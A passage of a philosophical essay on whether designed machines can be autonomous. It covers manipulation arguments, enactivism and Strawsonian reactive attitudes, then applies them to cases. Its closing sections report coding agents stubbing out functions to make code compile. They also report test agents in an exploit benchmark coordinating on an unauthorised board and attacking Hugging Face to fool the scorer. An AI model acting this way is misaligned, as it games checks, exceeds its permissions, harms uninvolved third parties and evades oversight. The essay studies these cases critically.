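Hakli and Mäkelä foresee a simpler version of this reply, that genes and upbringing determine people just as programs determine robots. They answer that the kind of determination matters, not determination itself, and that programming is closer to the kind that took away Beth's autonomy than to the way people normally acquire their values. But they describe the harmful kind as leaving an agent with attitudes she can't shed and did not arrange to have, and everyone naturally acquires some attitudes like that.

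They could avoid this problem by saying that only attitudes engineered by another agent count, since nobody engineered the baby's hunger. But they explicitly decline to say this, pointing out that on Mele's account compulsion can have a source that isn't an agent. The account has good reason to allow this. If a stroke, rather than a dean or brainwasher, had left Beth with Ann's values and no way to shed them, she would be no more autonomous than if she had been brainwashed.

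One could also reply that some compelled attitudes do little harm to autonomy. Mele's condition applies to one attitude at a time, so a woman who can't help getting hungry may still be autonomous in her love of cooking. Hakli and Mäkelä need the lack of authenticity to spread from a robot's reward function to everything rooted in it. But if it spreads that way in robots, it presumably does in people too, and the woman's love of cooking would then lack authenticity because it is rooted in hunger.

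A better version of the argument applies to one type of machine. People have many drives and can set one against another. A fasting monk can't stop being hungry, but he can refuse to eat because he cares more about something else. A robot that wanted everything else only as a means to raising one score would have nothing to set against that score. Its compelled attitude, the desire to raise the score, would control its other attitudes in a way that hunger doesn't control the monk. Whether the argument applies to a given machine therefore depends on whether the machine is built this way.

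### A reward that ends with the training

Many machines trained with rewards may not be built like this. In reinforcement learning, a reward function typically scores what the system did, and a separate procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the developer can delete the reward function and the system will still work. Turing's description of reward and punishment likewise specifies how the signals change the machine's later behaviour, but does not require the machine to want them.

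A reward function can shape a robot's aim without becoming that aim. Suppose an engineer trains a garden robot in a simulated garden, giving it a point for every moist bed, and then installs the finished program in a real robot, with no points. It would be much more natural to say that the robot wants moist beds than that it wants points, which it cannot receive or count. But it may not want moist beds either. If wet soil was always dark in the simulation, the robot may have learned to make soil dark, and in a real garden it might ignore a dry bed under black compost.

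Hakli and Mäkelä say that if we take the intentional stance, we should understand a reward function as a pro-attitude. Taking that stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. But we should then ascribe whatever desires best predict the system's behaviour, and for this robot that would be a desire for dark soil. The first step of their argument is also doubtful for language models. A trained language model produces text whenever someone runs it on a prompt, because that is what its function computes. It doesn't have to evaluate an objective first.

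This corrects their argument without refuting it. They can replace the reward function with the dispositions that training produced. The developers still instilled those before the system had any control over its mental life, which is the situation Mele had in mind when he extended his idea of innate attitudes. But the third step of the argument now needs evidence. A robot seemed obviously unable to shed a reward function its makers had wired into it, but a trained system might be able to shed a disposition it learned from examples. Engineers can often change such a disposition with a little further training, as they do when they undo a model's training to refuse, but the argument concerns whether the system could make the change itself.

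### Whether learning loosens the designer's hold

Turing attributes the state of an adult mind to its condition at birth, its education and its other experience. In a machine, a designer controls the initial condition and a teacher controls much of the education, but no one may have planned its other experience. So the more of a machine's attitudes come from that other experience, the less plausible it is to treat them as the designer's.

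Turing noticed a puzzle about machines that learn. A machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they cannot change, yet learning seems to change them. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws for two centuries under a constitution whose framers foresaw very few of them. Hakli and Mäkelä in effect reply that the framers still set the terms on which every law was passed.

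Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, applies the same objection to machines that rewrite their own programs. Courtenage argues that such a machine evaluates itself by standards that came from its original design, so it can never judge that design freely, and each new version inherits the manipulation of the one before.

This argument would apply to people too. The mercenary who turned against killing, like the woman who left politics for her family, probably judged one of his ends by another, without stepping outside everything his genes and upbringing had given him. If that makes a machine's self-correction someone else's doing, then his change of mind was someone else's doing too.

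Still, learning weakens the designer's control only if it gives the machine attitudes that can oppose the ones it started with. A teacher can control what a machine learns as tightly as a programmer controls what she writes, and Turing's teacher can get the behaviour she wants without knowing how the machine works inside. Dog breeders likewise shaped the temperament of terriers for centuries without knowing any genetics.

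### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage reaches a conclusion much like Hakli and Mäkelä's with a different argument. He uses the philosopher Robert Kane's idea of covert nonconstraining control, in which a controller secretly gives a person certain beliefs and desires, and the person then does exactly what the controller wants while feeling entirely free.

He distinguishes this from merely limiting someone's options. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and secretly arranges things so that Y can only choose between ways of harming Z, such as spreading rumours about Z or emptying Z's bank account. Courtenage thinks Y can still be responsible, because harming Z may be what Y wanted to do. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone, Courtenage thinks Y is not responsible, even though Y has as many options as in the first case.

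According to Courtenage, a design both limits what a machine can do and supplies the beliefs and desires by which it chooses. It has to do both, because people build a machine to achieve some goal of theirs, and a design that didn't steer the machine towards that goal would be useless to them. He concludes that machines are permanently in the position of manipulated people.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because a machine that can read could learn how it was designed. Courtenage says that manipulated people don't know where their desires came from, and that machines are similarly unaware of their design. But a developer could show a language model the document that guided its training, and the model could find fault with it. Knowing about the manipulation wouldn't free Beth if she still couldn't change, so the model's knowledge doesn't by itself show that it is autonomous. Still,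 a designer can work openly and give the machine a way to object, which the dean deliberately avoided doing with Beth.

Courtenage also makes an exception for companies that is hard to limit to them. Founders design companies to serve the founders' purposes, yet we blame companies for what they do. He argues that a company's decisions depend on its human members, whose wills are not part of the design. A board can, for example, adopt environmental goals that the founders never thought of. He says manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and in a company it is partial. A machine has no human members, so he thinks its design binds its will entirely.

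A designer who writes every line of a program may totally manipulate it, but a language model also learns from text by millions of people who had no part in its design and often disagree with one another. If only total manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility, it is difficult to see why such a model must always be excused. The text doesn't make the model autonomous, though, because an influence outside the designer's control may also be outside the model's.

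### How abstract a design would have to be

Courtenage himself takes seriously the objection that a design might be so general that it leaves the machine enough room to be responsible. He imagines a robot with the goal of making people happy by being happy itself. Its makers give it a general definition of happiness, so that it can recognise happy people, and leave it to learn from them how to achieve its goal. He thinks there could be a threshold below which the influence of a design no longer excuses the machine. He compares this to the philosopher Michael Garnett's suggestion that people can be free enough to lead a decent life even though teachers and others have influenced them. But he doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to define it.

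The generality of a robot's goal seems to be the wrong measure of its autonomy. A robot could have the very abstract goal of making people happy, with many ways to pursue it, yet be unable to change that goal even if it came to think that honesty mattered more. Another robot might start with the narrow goal of keeping six flower beds moist, and later give that up because it had come to care about the river the water came from. The second robot had the more specific design but seems to have more control over its values. Mele's test, whether the agent could shed the attitude, explains this difference better than the abstractness of the goal does.

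However, abstract goals may be easier to shed in practice. A robot told only to keep a moisture reading above 30% has little to think about, compared with one that has to work out for itself what happiness is, which will probably think about why people value happiness and may find reasons against its goal.

### Design cases and what they demand of a designer

Gudmunsen (2023) held in his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, that systems people design generally can't be responsible because they aren't autonomous, but that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents. He thought it more promising to let artificial agents evolve, as simulated organisms do in artificial life research.

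Evolving a machine instead of designing it directly may do less for its autonomy than it seems to. In Turing's comparison between teaching machines and evolution, the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection, and picking the winners is still a way of designing, though a slower one. If programs competed in a simulation and nobody picked the winners, the resulting agents would have no designer. But their evolved drives could still be as compelled as any an engineer had written, because Mele's kind of compulsion doesn't require an agent to do the compelling.

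In 2025, he went further and argued, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. He draws on several replies philosophers have given to design cases, which are thought experiments about agents whose character someone else planned. He argues that each reply allows for designing a responsible agent, but that some constrain the designer much more than others.

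In a later example of Mele's, a goddess called Diana knows everything about the present state of a deterministic world and its laws. She assembles a human zygote, atom by atom, so that the man who grows from it will perform a certain action thirty years later. The man, Ernie, has an ordinary childhood, reasons well and can revise his values. When the time comes, he thinks carefully about what to do and performs the action Diana wanted. Four common replies to such cases, if applied to a robot, would require different things of its builder.

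| Verdict on Ernie | Reason | What the robot's builder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| He governs himself, and Diana's plan is irrelevant | Only an agent's present capacities matter | Give the robot the capacities to reflect and to respond to reasons |
| He governs himself, though Beth does not | He formed his values over a normal life and could have shed them | Let the robot form its values through experience and leave it able to revise them |
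| He does not govern himself | Another agent planned this very action | Avoid planning the robot's particular actions |
| He does not govern himself | Earlier causes had already settled what he would do | Leave some of the robot's choices undetermined |

The first demand is the easiest to meet, since it is an engineering problem that Hakli and Mäkelä already grant engineers could solve. But anyone who relies on this reply must also apply it to Beth and accept that she governs herself as soon as the brainwashers have finished.

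The second reply keeps the usual judgement about Beth. Under this reply, a robot's makers cannot deliver it with a complete set of fixed values, and they must accept that it may outgrow the values they gave it. Fischer, who requires an agent to take responsibility for the mechanism it acts from, would add that the robot must come to see itself as an agent. A company that sells garden robots might be reluctant to meet these conditions, because its customers want robots that keep watering.

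Most developers already satisfy the third demand in part. The people who train a language model don't know what users will ask it, so they can't plan each answer as Diana planned Ernie's action. They do plan certain kinds of answer, such as refusals to help with weapons, and on this view the model would be least autonomous when giving those. Oddly, this means two models might refuse the same request after the same reasoning, and one would be less autonomous only because somebody had hoped it would refuse.

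The fourth demand is the hardest to meet. A random element wouldn't be enough, just as it wasn't for the share-buying program, and Courtenage adds that the machine would follow the random draw because it was designed to. Those who think that people make undetermined choices must explain how such a choice differs from a random event in the brain. If they can, an engineer might learn from the explanation what to build. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, machines are made of the same subatomic material as people, so any indeterminacy that physics allows in a brain could also be present in a machine.

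Some philosophers draw a broader conclusion from Ernie's case. They think he is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world, and that if he isn't responsible, nobody is. On this view, robots aren't responsible, but neither are their designers, and having a designer makes no difference.

### Which premise each side must give up

Hakli and Mäkelä hold that an attitude can be compelled without an agent compelling it, and that actions rooted in a compelled attitude aren't autonomous. People are almost certainly born with some attitudes they can't shed. Combined with their two claims, this implies that much of what people do isn't autonomous either. They say at the outset that they want to leave open whether humans meet the conditions for responsibility. But they also set out to support the intuition that robots lack something human adults have, and to do that they must give up one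 of their two claims.

If they give up the first and say that attitudes are compelled only when another agent engineered them, they must explain why Beth would be better off if a stroke had changed her in the same way. Giving up the second seems more reasonable. They could then say that a compelled attitude undermines autonomy only when the agent has nothing to weigh against it. But this rules out only the robot that wants everything for the sake of a single score, and we would have to examine the others one by one.

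Those who think a designed machine can govern itself also have to give something up. If they say that the right capacities are enough, however the machine got them, they must abandon the judgement that the dean destroyed Beth's autonomy, which few people would find easy. If they keep that judgement, they must accept that no list of present capacities can show that a machine is autonomous. An engineer could build a robot with every capacity on the list and still not know, when she switched it on, whether its values were its own. To know that, she would also have to know which of those values it could drop if it found good reason to.

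## Whether autonomy needs a living body or recognition by others

Even if an engineer knew which values a robot could drop, two views would deny that such abilities are enough to make it autonomous. Some biologists and philosophers hold that an autonomous system has to produce and maintain itself, as living things do. An account that draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson makes autonomy depend on how a community responds to an agent, so nobody could tell whether an agent is autonomous by examining it alone.

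### A cell and a robot that recharges itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the property they thought distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a bacterium, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays and the molecules drift too far apart to react.

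Varela calls this circular arrangement organisational closure, though sugar still enters the cell and waste leaves it. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains that outside events can trigger changes in such a system but can't control them. The same dose of salt may affect two species of bacteria differently because their chemistry differs. But a hammer also affects a sponge and a brick differently, so the definition has to rest mainly on the circular production.

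Suppose a garden robot drives to its charging dock whenever its battery falls to 20%. This differs from feeding because the electricity doesn't rebuild the robot's wheels, casing or battery, which a factory made and a mechanic replaces. If the robot runs flat in October, it stays undamaged and works again when someone charges it in spring. A starved cell falls apart because each of its processes runs down without the others. Enactivists, who think that cognition arises from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, call this condition precariousness.

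Because the cell is precarious, things can be good or bad for it without anyone setting a standard. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it, whereas a charge of 20% is low for the robot because an engineer picked that number.

A candle flame maintains itself in a way, since its heat melts the wax that fuels it, but nobody thinks it acts. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee held that action requires a choice between alternatives. Tomczyk points out that this presupposes a kind of causation that natural laws don't govern, which would be a lot to assume just to explain a bacterium. Ezequiel Di Paolo instead requires adaptivity, the power to improve one's situation when conditions worsen. A bacterium can do this by swimming towards more sugar, but a flame can't move to a fresh candle. For Di Paolo, adaptivity comes in degrees, while a system either produces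 itself or doesn't.

### Where the system ends

Popa's three conditions for agency are that a system be distinct, act by itself and follow a norm. They come from a 2009 proposal by Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who also require the norm to come from the agent's own conditions of survival. A person with Parkinson's disease is distinct and is the source of her tremors, but the tremors serve no such norm, so they aren't her actions. When a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the move benefits the kitten, but the mother makes it, so it isn't the kitten's action.

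Fred Cummins objected that we could treat the cat and kitten as one system, and then the movement would come from inside it. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw boundaries differently depending on what they are studying. She also argues that a person and the computer program they are using can together form an autonomous agent, and so can some groups, although neither the pair nor the group is alive as a whole. She concludes that a system needn't be alive to be autonomous.

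Her examples are weak evidence about a machine with no living parts. She says herself that when a person works with a program, the person supplies the intention and the values. Groups raise the same difficulty. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described a group as a network of communications that produce further communications, which would make the group self-producing without counting people as its parts. John Mingers replied that Luhmann never explained how one communication produces another without the people who speak and listen. We could also count the garden robot, its owner, the factory and the mechanic together as one self-maintaining system, but we would learn nothing about the robot by doing so.

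### Habits that keep themselves going

People write books, watch films and vote, and bodily survival doesn't directly explain any of this. Enactivists therefore describe a further kind of self-maintenance, sensorimotor autonomy, in which a pattern of behaviour keeps itself going. For example, a woman who walks along the river every evening may feel restless if she stays at home, so she goes out again, which strengthens the habit. The walk also helps her sleep, so she gets up in time to swim. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, hold that a person's habits together form an identity, such as being a philosopher, and that the norms guiding her conduct come from that identity.

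Habits could matter for machine autonomy because they might sustain one another without a metabolism. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo asks whether habits are a higher form of autonomous identity, and draws consequences for robots from models that adapt to a distorted visual field. In a typical model, a simulated robot steers towards a light using two sensors. The connections in its artificial nervous system change only when its activity leaves a stable range. If a researcher swaps the left and right sensors, the robot heads away from the light and the activity leaves the stable range. The connections then keep changing until the robot approaches the light again.

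When its sensors are swapped, the robot recovers a way of behaving without following a stored rule for the swap. But the researcher arranged for the network's stability to coincide with approaching the light, and the program would keep running even if the network never became stable. The model therefore shows how a habit could restore itself, but not that failing to restore it would harm the robot.

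### Goals that come from a robot's body

In 2005, the philosopher Willem Haselager asked what makes a goal a robot's own and looked for the answer in the robot's body. On this approach, a goal can belong to a robot if pursuing it helps keep the robot's body in a stable condition, even if the robot isn't free to ignore the goal.

Hakli and Mäkelä would call such a goal compelled. On the view that autonomy needs a living body, a goal is the agent's own if it serves the agent, so a baby's hunger is her own even though she can't get rid of it.

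*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, starts from a similar complaint, that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't specify whose goals they are. Man and Damasio propose machines whose overriding goal is self-preservation, modelled on homeostasis, the process that keeps an organism's internal conditions within liveable limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suspect that such a machine would discover its basic values instead of getting them from a designer. They also think human intelligence grew out of the same struggle to stay alive.

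But an engineer could install self-preservation as easily as any other goal. One way to tell an installed goal from a robot's own need would be to delete the instruction and see whether the need remains. If a robot instructed to stay out of the rain could sit in it unharmed, it was only following an order. If its soft skin cracked when wet and the cracks spread to its motors, it would still need to keep dry after the deletion. But it might no longer try to, so having a need isn't the same as having a goal.

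### Why language models fail this test

Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail two of the three conditions and only partly meet the other. A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and running it doesn't change it. It is even hard to say what the individual would be, because the text being processed keeps changing, the trained network is a fixed set of operations on that text, and the computer works the same way whatever program it runs.

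Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a model has no norms of its own. Training adjusts it by a measure of error that people chose, and nothing happens to it if it answers badly. They add that a model can often find its mistakes if someone asks but never notices them otherwise. This last claim is weaker now, since models that reason at length often correct an earlier step without a new prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that developers trained the models to do this, and that a correction still makes no difference to whether the model continues to exist.

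Barandiaran and Almendros are more willing to grant that a language model is the source of what it does. A prompt starts it, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Developers strengthen this effect by adding stored notes, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to consult. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a plain model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control by leaving himself notes. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" and classify language models, even with these additions, as automata, which carry out operations, rather than agents, which act.

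A program that had to earn its own running costs would be a harder case for their argument. Suppose a program built around a language model did translation work for money and spent its earnings on computer time, and nobody else would pay to run it. It would stop running if it worked badly, so it would have something like a need to earn. But its trained network would remain intact on a disk after it stopped, like the flat robot in the shed, and it would still depend on people to make its chips. The intact network counts against it more than the dependence on people does, because a bacterium doesn't make its own sugar either.

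### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that language models do well by this standard. For example, you might take an umbrella because you have read that it will rain and you know what umbrellas are for. A language model can draw the same inference and, if it can't pick up the umbrella itself, tell you to take it.

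The idea of self-production describes an arrangement of processes, whatever they are made of, so it doesn't exclude machines because of their material. Varela treated autopoiesis as the biochemical form of a more general autonomy. Tomczyk thinks an artificial agent may one day have the functional characteristics of an organism without being biologically alive. The dispute is therefore about how much of an organism's organisation a machine must share. A functionalist may be satisfied if a robot recognises a drought and changes its plans, while an enactivist also wants the robot's underlying processes to sustain one another.

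Suppose a programmer simulates a bacterium in such detail that simulated reactions build a simulated membrane, and the whole pattern breaks up if the reactions stop. An enactivist could object that these reactions maintain nothing, because the computer keeps running after the simulated bacterium dies. A functionalist could answer that a pond also remains after a real bacterium dies in it.

Some philosophers of biology describe agency as adaptive behaviour whose norms arise from an organism's biological autonomy. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) assesses their claim that robots with bodies aren't agents. Their description excludes robots by definition, so it can't also be evidence that robots lack agency. We would still need to know what a robot lacks because it doesn't produce itself as an organism does.

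### Needs and reasons

Probably nothing matters to the robot. Self-maintenance explains very well how something can matter to a bacterium, and how a bacterium can go wrong by its own standard, as when it swims towards a chemical that resembles its food but doesn't feed it. Self-maintenance also helps explain how an agent gets its first goal. If the agent's needs already give it a standard, it doesn't have to choose that goal from nothing.

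A bacterium needs sugar but can't ask whether it should pursue it. It has no reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because it can't recognise a consideration as counting against what it is doing. Formosa and colleagues draw a similar distinction between basic agency, which they illustrate with the bacterium and say current AI systems lack, and full autonomy, which they reserve for agents that can reflect on their values. They leave open the possibility that an artificial system might have basic agency without being conscious.

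People also act for reasons that conflict with their needs. A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food because she wants other prisoners to get a fair trial. Enactivists can reply that she is maintaining a different identity, as someone who stands by her cause. This reply works less well for the mercenary who became a peace activist. If he acted to preserve an identity, it was one he didn't yet have. A better explanation is that he came to see the killing as wrong, which self-maintenance neither predicts nor rules out.

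Self-maintenance therefore seems to explain having needs, and perhaps caring about anything at all, but it doesn't explain weighing one concern against another. It may still be necessary for acting on reasons if only a being with something to lose can have reasons, but nobody has shown that only such a being can. A woman who plants an oak for people who will live long after her death has a reason that doesn't depend on what she stands to lose.

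Under this account, a machine would count as autonomous if it continually rebuilt the parts it depended on, would break down if it stopped, and changed how it dealt with its surroundings to avoid breaking down. If sensorimotor autonomy is enough, a robot whose habits sustained one another and could be permanently lost might also qualify. An artificial cell made in a laboratory could qualify without understanding anything, even though a machine that reasoned as well as any judge might not.

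### Resentment as a test of autonomy

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* takes up the dispute over whether moral responsibility makes sense if determinism is true. Pessimists say it doesn't, and that blame and punishment are then unjustified, while optimists disagree. Strawson looked at how people respond to one another, and described what he called reactive attitudes, the natural human reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. They include resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, as well as indignation on someone else's behalf and guilt about one's own conduct.

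If a passenger on a crowded bus hurts you, you may resent it until you realise that it was an accident. You then excuse her but still treat her as responsible in general. The Open University's course material on Strawson explains that people withhold some of these attitudes from a small child because of who the child is or what the child is like. They take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat the child partly as someone to manage or train. He observed that you can fight or negotiate with a person you see wholly in this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

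On this view, a machine counts as autonomous when members of the moral community respond to its acts with reactive attitudes, such as resentment or gratitude. If a robot floods your roses, and you and your neighbours resent the robot and not its manufacturer, the robot is autonomous. Nobody has to check whether it has desires or a self-producing body, or who planned its values, just as people don't examine one another's brains before feeling grateful.

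### Attitudes that miss their target

People also resent printers when they jam, and the account would be useless if that resentment made a printer autonomous. Williams (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, says that such anger isn't one of the participant attitudes, which we take towards people we treat as fellow members of a moral relationship. On this view, our emotional responses to machines don't make the machines responsible until they can reason with us and help shape our moral norms.

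It was more understandable for players to hold the remote-controlled Robovie accountable than it is for people to blame a printer, because Robovie talked back. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* suggests that a robot that objects to being switched off is more likely to seem like a living being with its own beliefs and desires. But an engineer could record such an objection in an afternoon without making the robot any more autonomous.

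Attitudes towards machines aren't stable either. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people twice each about AI companions that mattered to them. Six used the companion app Replika and five used ChatGPT. One woman felt hurt by something her companion wrote and asked whether it really thought that of her. She could have pressed a button for a different reply, but she felt she was speaking with someone. Another was more forgiving when ChatGPT forgot things than when her husband did, because she attributed its lapses to how OpenAI had built it. De Ruiter points out that this isn't forgiveness in Strawson's sense, since the woman didn't think the program had done wrong. A student felt guilty about ordering ChatGPT to summarise an article, then said that technical limits kept her from treating it as a real friend.

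De Ruiter chose to interview people who already had close relationships with these programs, so the interviews aren't evidence of what a whole community feels. But they show that one person can switch between reactive and objective attitudes towards the same program. It would be strange if the program's autonomy changed whenever that person's attitude did.

Communities have also withheld these attitudes from people who deserved them. Slaveholding societies treated enslaved people as property and readily blamed and punished them, but gave little or no weight to their resentment. If autonomy consisted in the community's attitudes, enslaved people would have lacked some of it until others began to respond to them properly. But they were already forming their own values and planning escapes. In Feinberg's terms, they kept the capacity for self-government even though slavery took away much of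 the condition.

### Which attitudes are appropriate

A Strawsonian can reply that only appropriate attitudes count. We correct our attitudes all the time, as the passenger on the bus does, and we would give up our anger at the printer if we thought about it. But to say which attitudes are appropriate, we have to look at what they are about.

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to resent AI. De Ruiter reports that Tollon and Daniel Tigard think AI systems meet the conditions for exemption from resentment, in Tigard's case because they can't show good or ill will. Gregory Antill thinks resentment can be justified if a system has principles that align its values, beliefs, goals and behaviour. Dong An argues that AI can itself express reactive attitudes if emotions are a matter of function. Andrew Rebera's example is a self-driving car that hits someone. The victim would usually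 be angry with the driver, but there isn't one. It seems odd to resent the car, and the designers only allowed the accident to happen, so the victim's anger is real but has no clear target.

Reactive attitudes are therefore at best evidence of autonomy. The attitudes of others may also help an agent become autonomous. Formosa and colleagues say that a fully autonomous agent needs self-respect and self-trust, and must see itself as entitled to set its own ends among its peers. A child probably acquires these attitudes partly because adults listen to her complaints and expect her to answer theirs. A machine might need similar treatment to learn to govern itself, but people's attitudes alone wouldn't make it autonomous.

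On the simplest Strawsonian account, any machine would qualify if a community had settled into resenting and thanking it, however it worked. On a more careful version, the machine would have to be able to take part in the exchange. If a garden robot flooded a neighbour's roses and he complained, it would have to be able to tell whether the complaint was fair, change what it did if he was right, and argue with him if he was wrong. A recorded apology wouldn't be enough, because it would be the same whether or not the robot had flooded anything.

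## Applying the tests to three machines

A thermostat, a set of coding agents and a group of agents that attacked a company's computers have very different abilities. Nobody thinks the thermostat governs itself, so no test that it passes can be enough to show that a machine does. The coding agents did what an engineer asked, while the attacking agents did much that nobody had asked for.

### A thermostat

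Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. It has the ability to keep a room warm. Suppose also that it keeps the room in this range for 90% of the day, the most possible with that boiler, and that switching the boiler at random would do so for 30%. Its goal-directedness score is then (90 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 1. This is higher than many of the block-stacking models' scores, but only because the thermostat cannot do less than its best.

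The thermostat also works independently, at the lowest level, and has a memory of sorts. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether it was on a moment ago. Suppose the room spends half its time between 19 and 21 degrees, with the heating equally likely to be on or off. Someone who knows only the current temperature gains half a bit of information from the thermostat's previous state, so the thermostat scores 0.5 bits on the measure of autonomy. But it fails Dung's stricter test because it doesn't learn.

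The thermostat fails the remaining tests more simply. If somebody puts a hot lamp under the sensor, it turns off the heating in a freezing room, and neither ice on the window nor a shivering child will make it turn the heating back on, because it only detects temperature and doesn't recognise reasons. A person chose its temperature range, and it has nothing to weigh against that choice. Philosophers who disagree about Ernie, a man designed by a goddess, would agree that the thermostat fails, since it can't reflect or revise anything and does what its maker planned. It also doesn't rebuild its own parts and can't tell whether a complaint about the cold is fair.

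### The agents that rewrote Bun

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents built on Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

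Sumner organised the work into about 50 workflows, programs that hand out tasks to many agents in a loop. Typically, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 agents ran at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, and none of it worked yet. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors and kept working until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six kinds of computer.

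This is strong evidence of ability, because the tests were older than the translation and Sumner says the agents skipped and deleted none of them. The tests weren't complete, though, and the new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all since repaired. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source. The programmer Willison (2026) found a version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than the latest official release. That supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic is using the translation, but not his account of how much the agents did alone.

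Nobody measured how well these agents could have done at their best, so we can't calculate their goal-directedness. One episode suggests that they sometimes did less than they could. When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, or translate into a form the computer can run, they replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. They later showed that they could repair such functions. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the placeholders stopped appearing within a few hours.

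The agents worked out how to write the code, but Sumner decided to have it translated, set the stages and decided when the work was finished. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to convert the code, and tried three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read what the agents produced and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. At the end, he checked that the tests had actually run and put the new version in place himself. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the agents were largely autonomous from him about the code but not about the project.

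They may also have responded to reasons. In one case, a reviewing agent pointed out that the program would free the same piece of memory twice, and another agent fixed the error. But Sumner's workflows had reviewers assume that the code was wrong, so they presumably raised some bad objections too. He doesn't report how often the correcting agents rejected one, so we can't tell whether they were responding to the faults or accepting whatever the reviewers said.

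The test of ends is easier to apply. Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code wants it accepted and that the Claude that reviews it wants to find problems. Both were the same model, so whatever they "wanted" came from the roles he had given them.

Claude Code, the product that ran the agents, itself runs on Bun, and since June 2026 it has used the version the agents wrote. The agents therefore rebuilt something that later agents depend on, which sounds a little like self-maintenance, as when a cell builds its own membrane. But the old version would have gone on working, so nothing would have happened to the agents if they had left Bun alone. People also chose to install the new version, and the trained model did not change.

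### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a target program and must retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag, by using one particular flaw in the program. Under the instructions, each agent had to use only that flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

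Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

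Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 (58%) joined the attack. That probably understates how willing they were to join, since only 533 were active there while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of those took part. But we can't infer from either figure what a typical agent would have done, because these agents had already departed from OpenAI's plan by using the board, which the great majority of the agents in the test never did.

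Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce flags without using the flaws. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag.

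Wijk and colleagues say the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. The agents were wrong about the scorer, much as a garden robot is wrong when its map shows roses where there is gravel. The scorer never checked how they got their flags, so they could have submitted them at once for full marks, and their days of effort gained them nothing.

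The evidence about motive comes mostly from what the agents wrote in their reasoning. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They had six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves.

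Written reasoning can misrepresent why an agent acts, but here the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, which makes little sense if their only goal was the answer.

### Reasons, ends and origin in the attack

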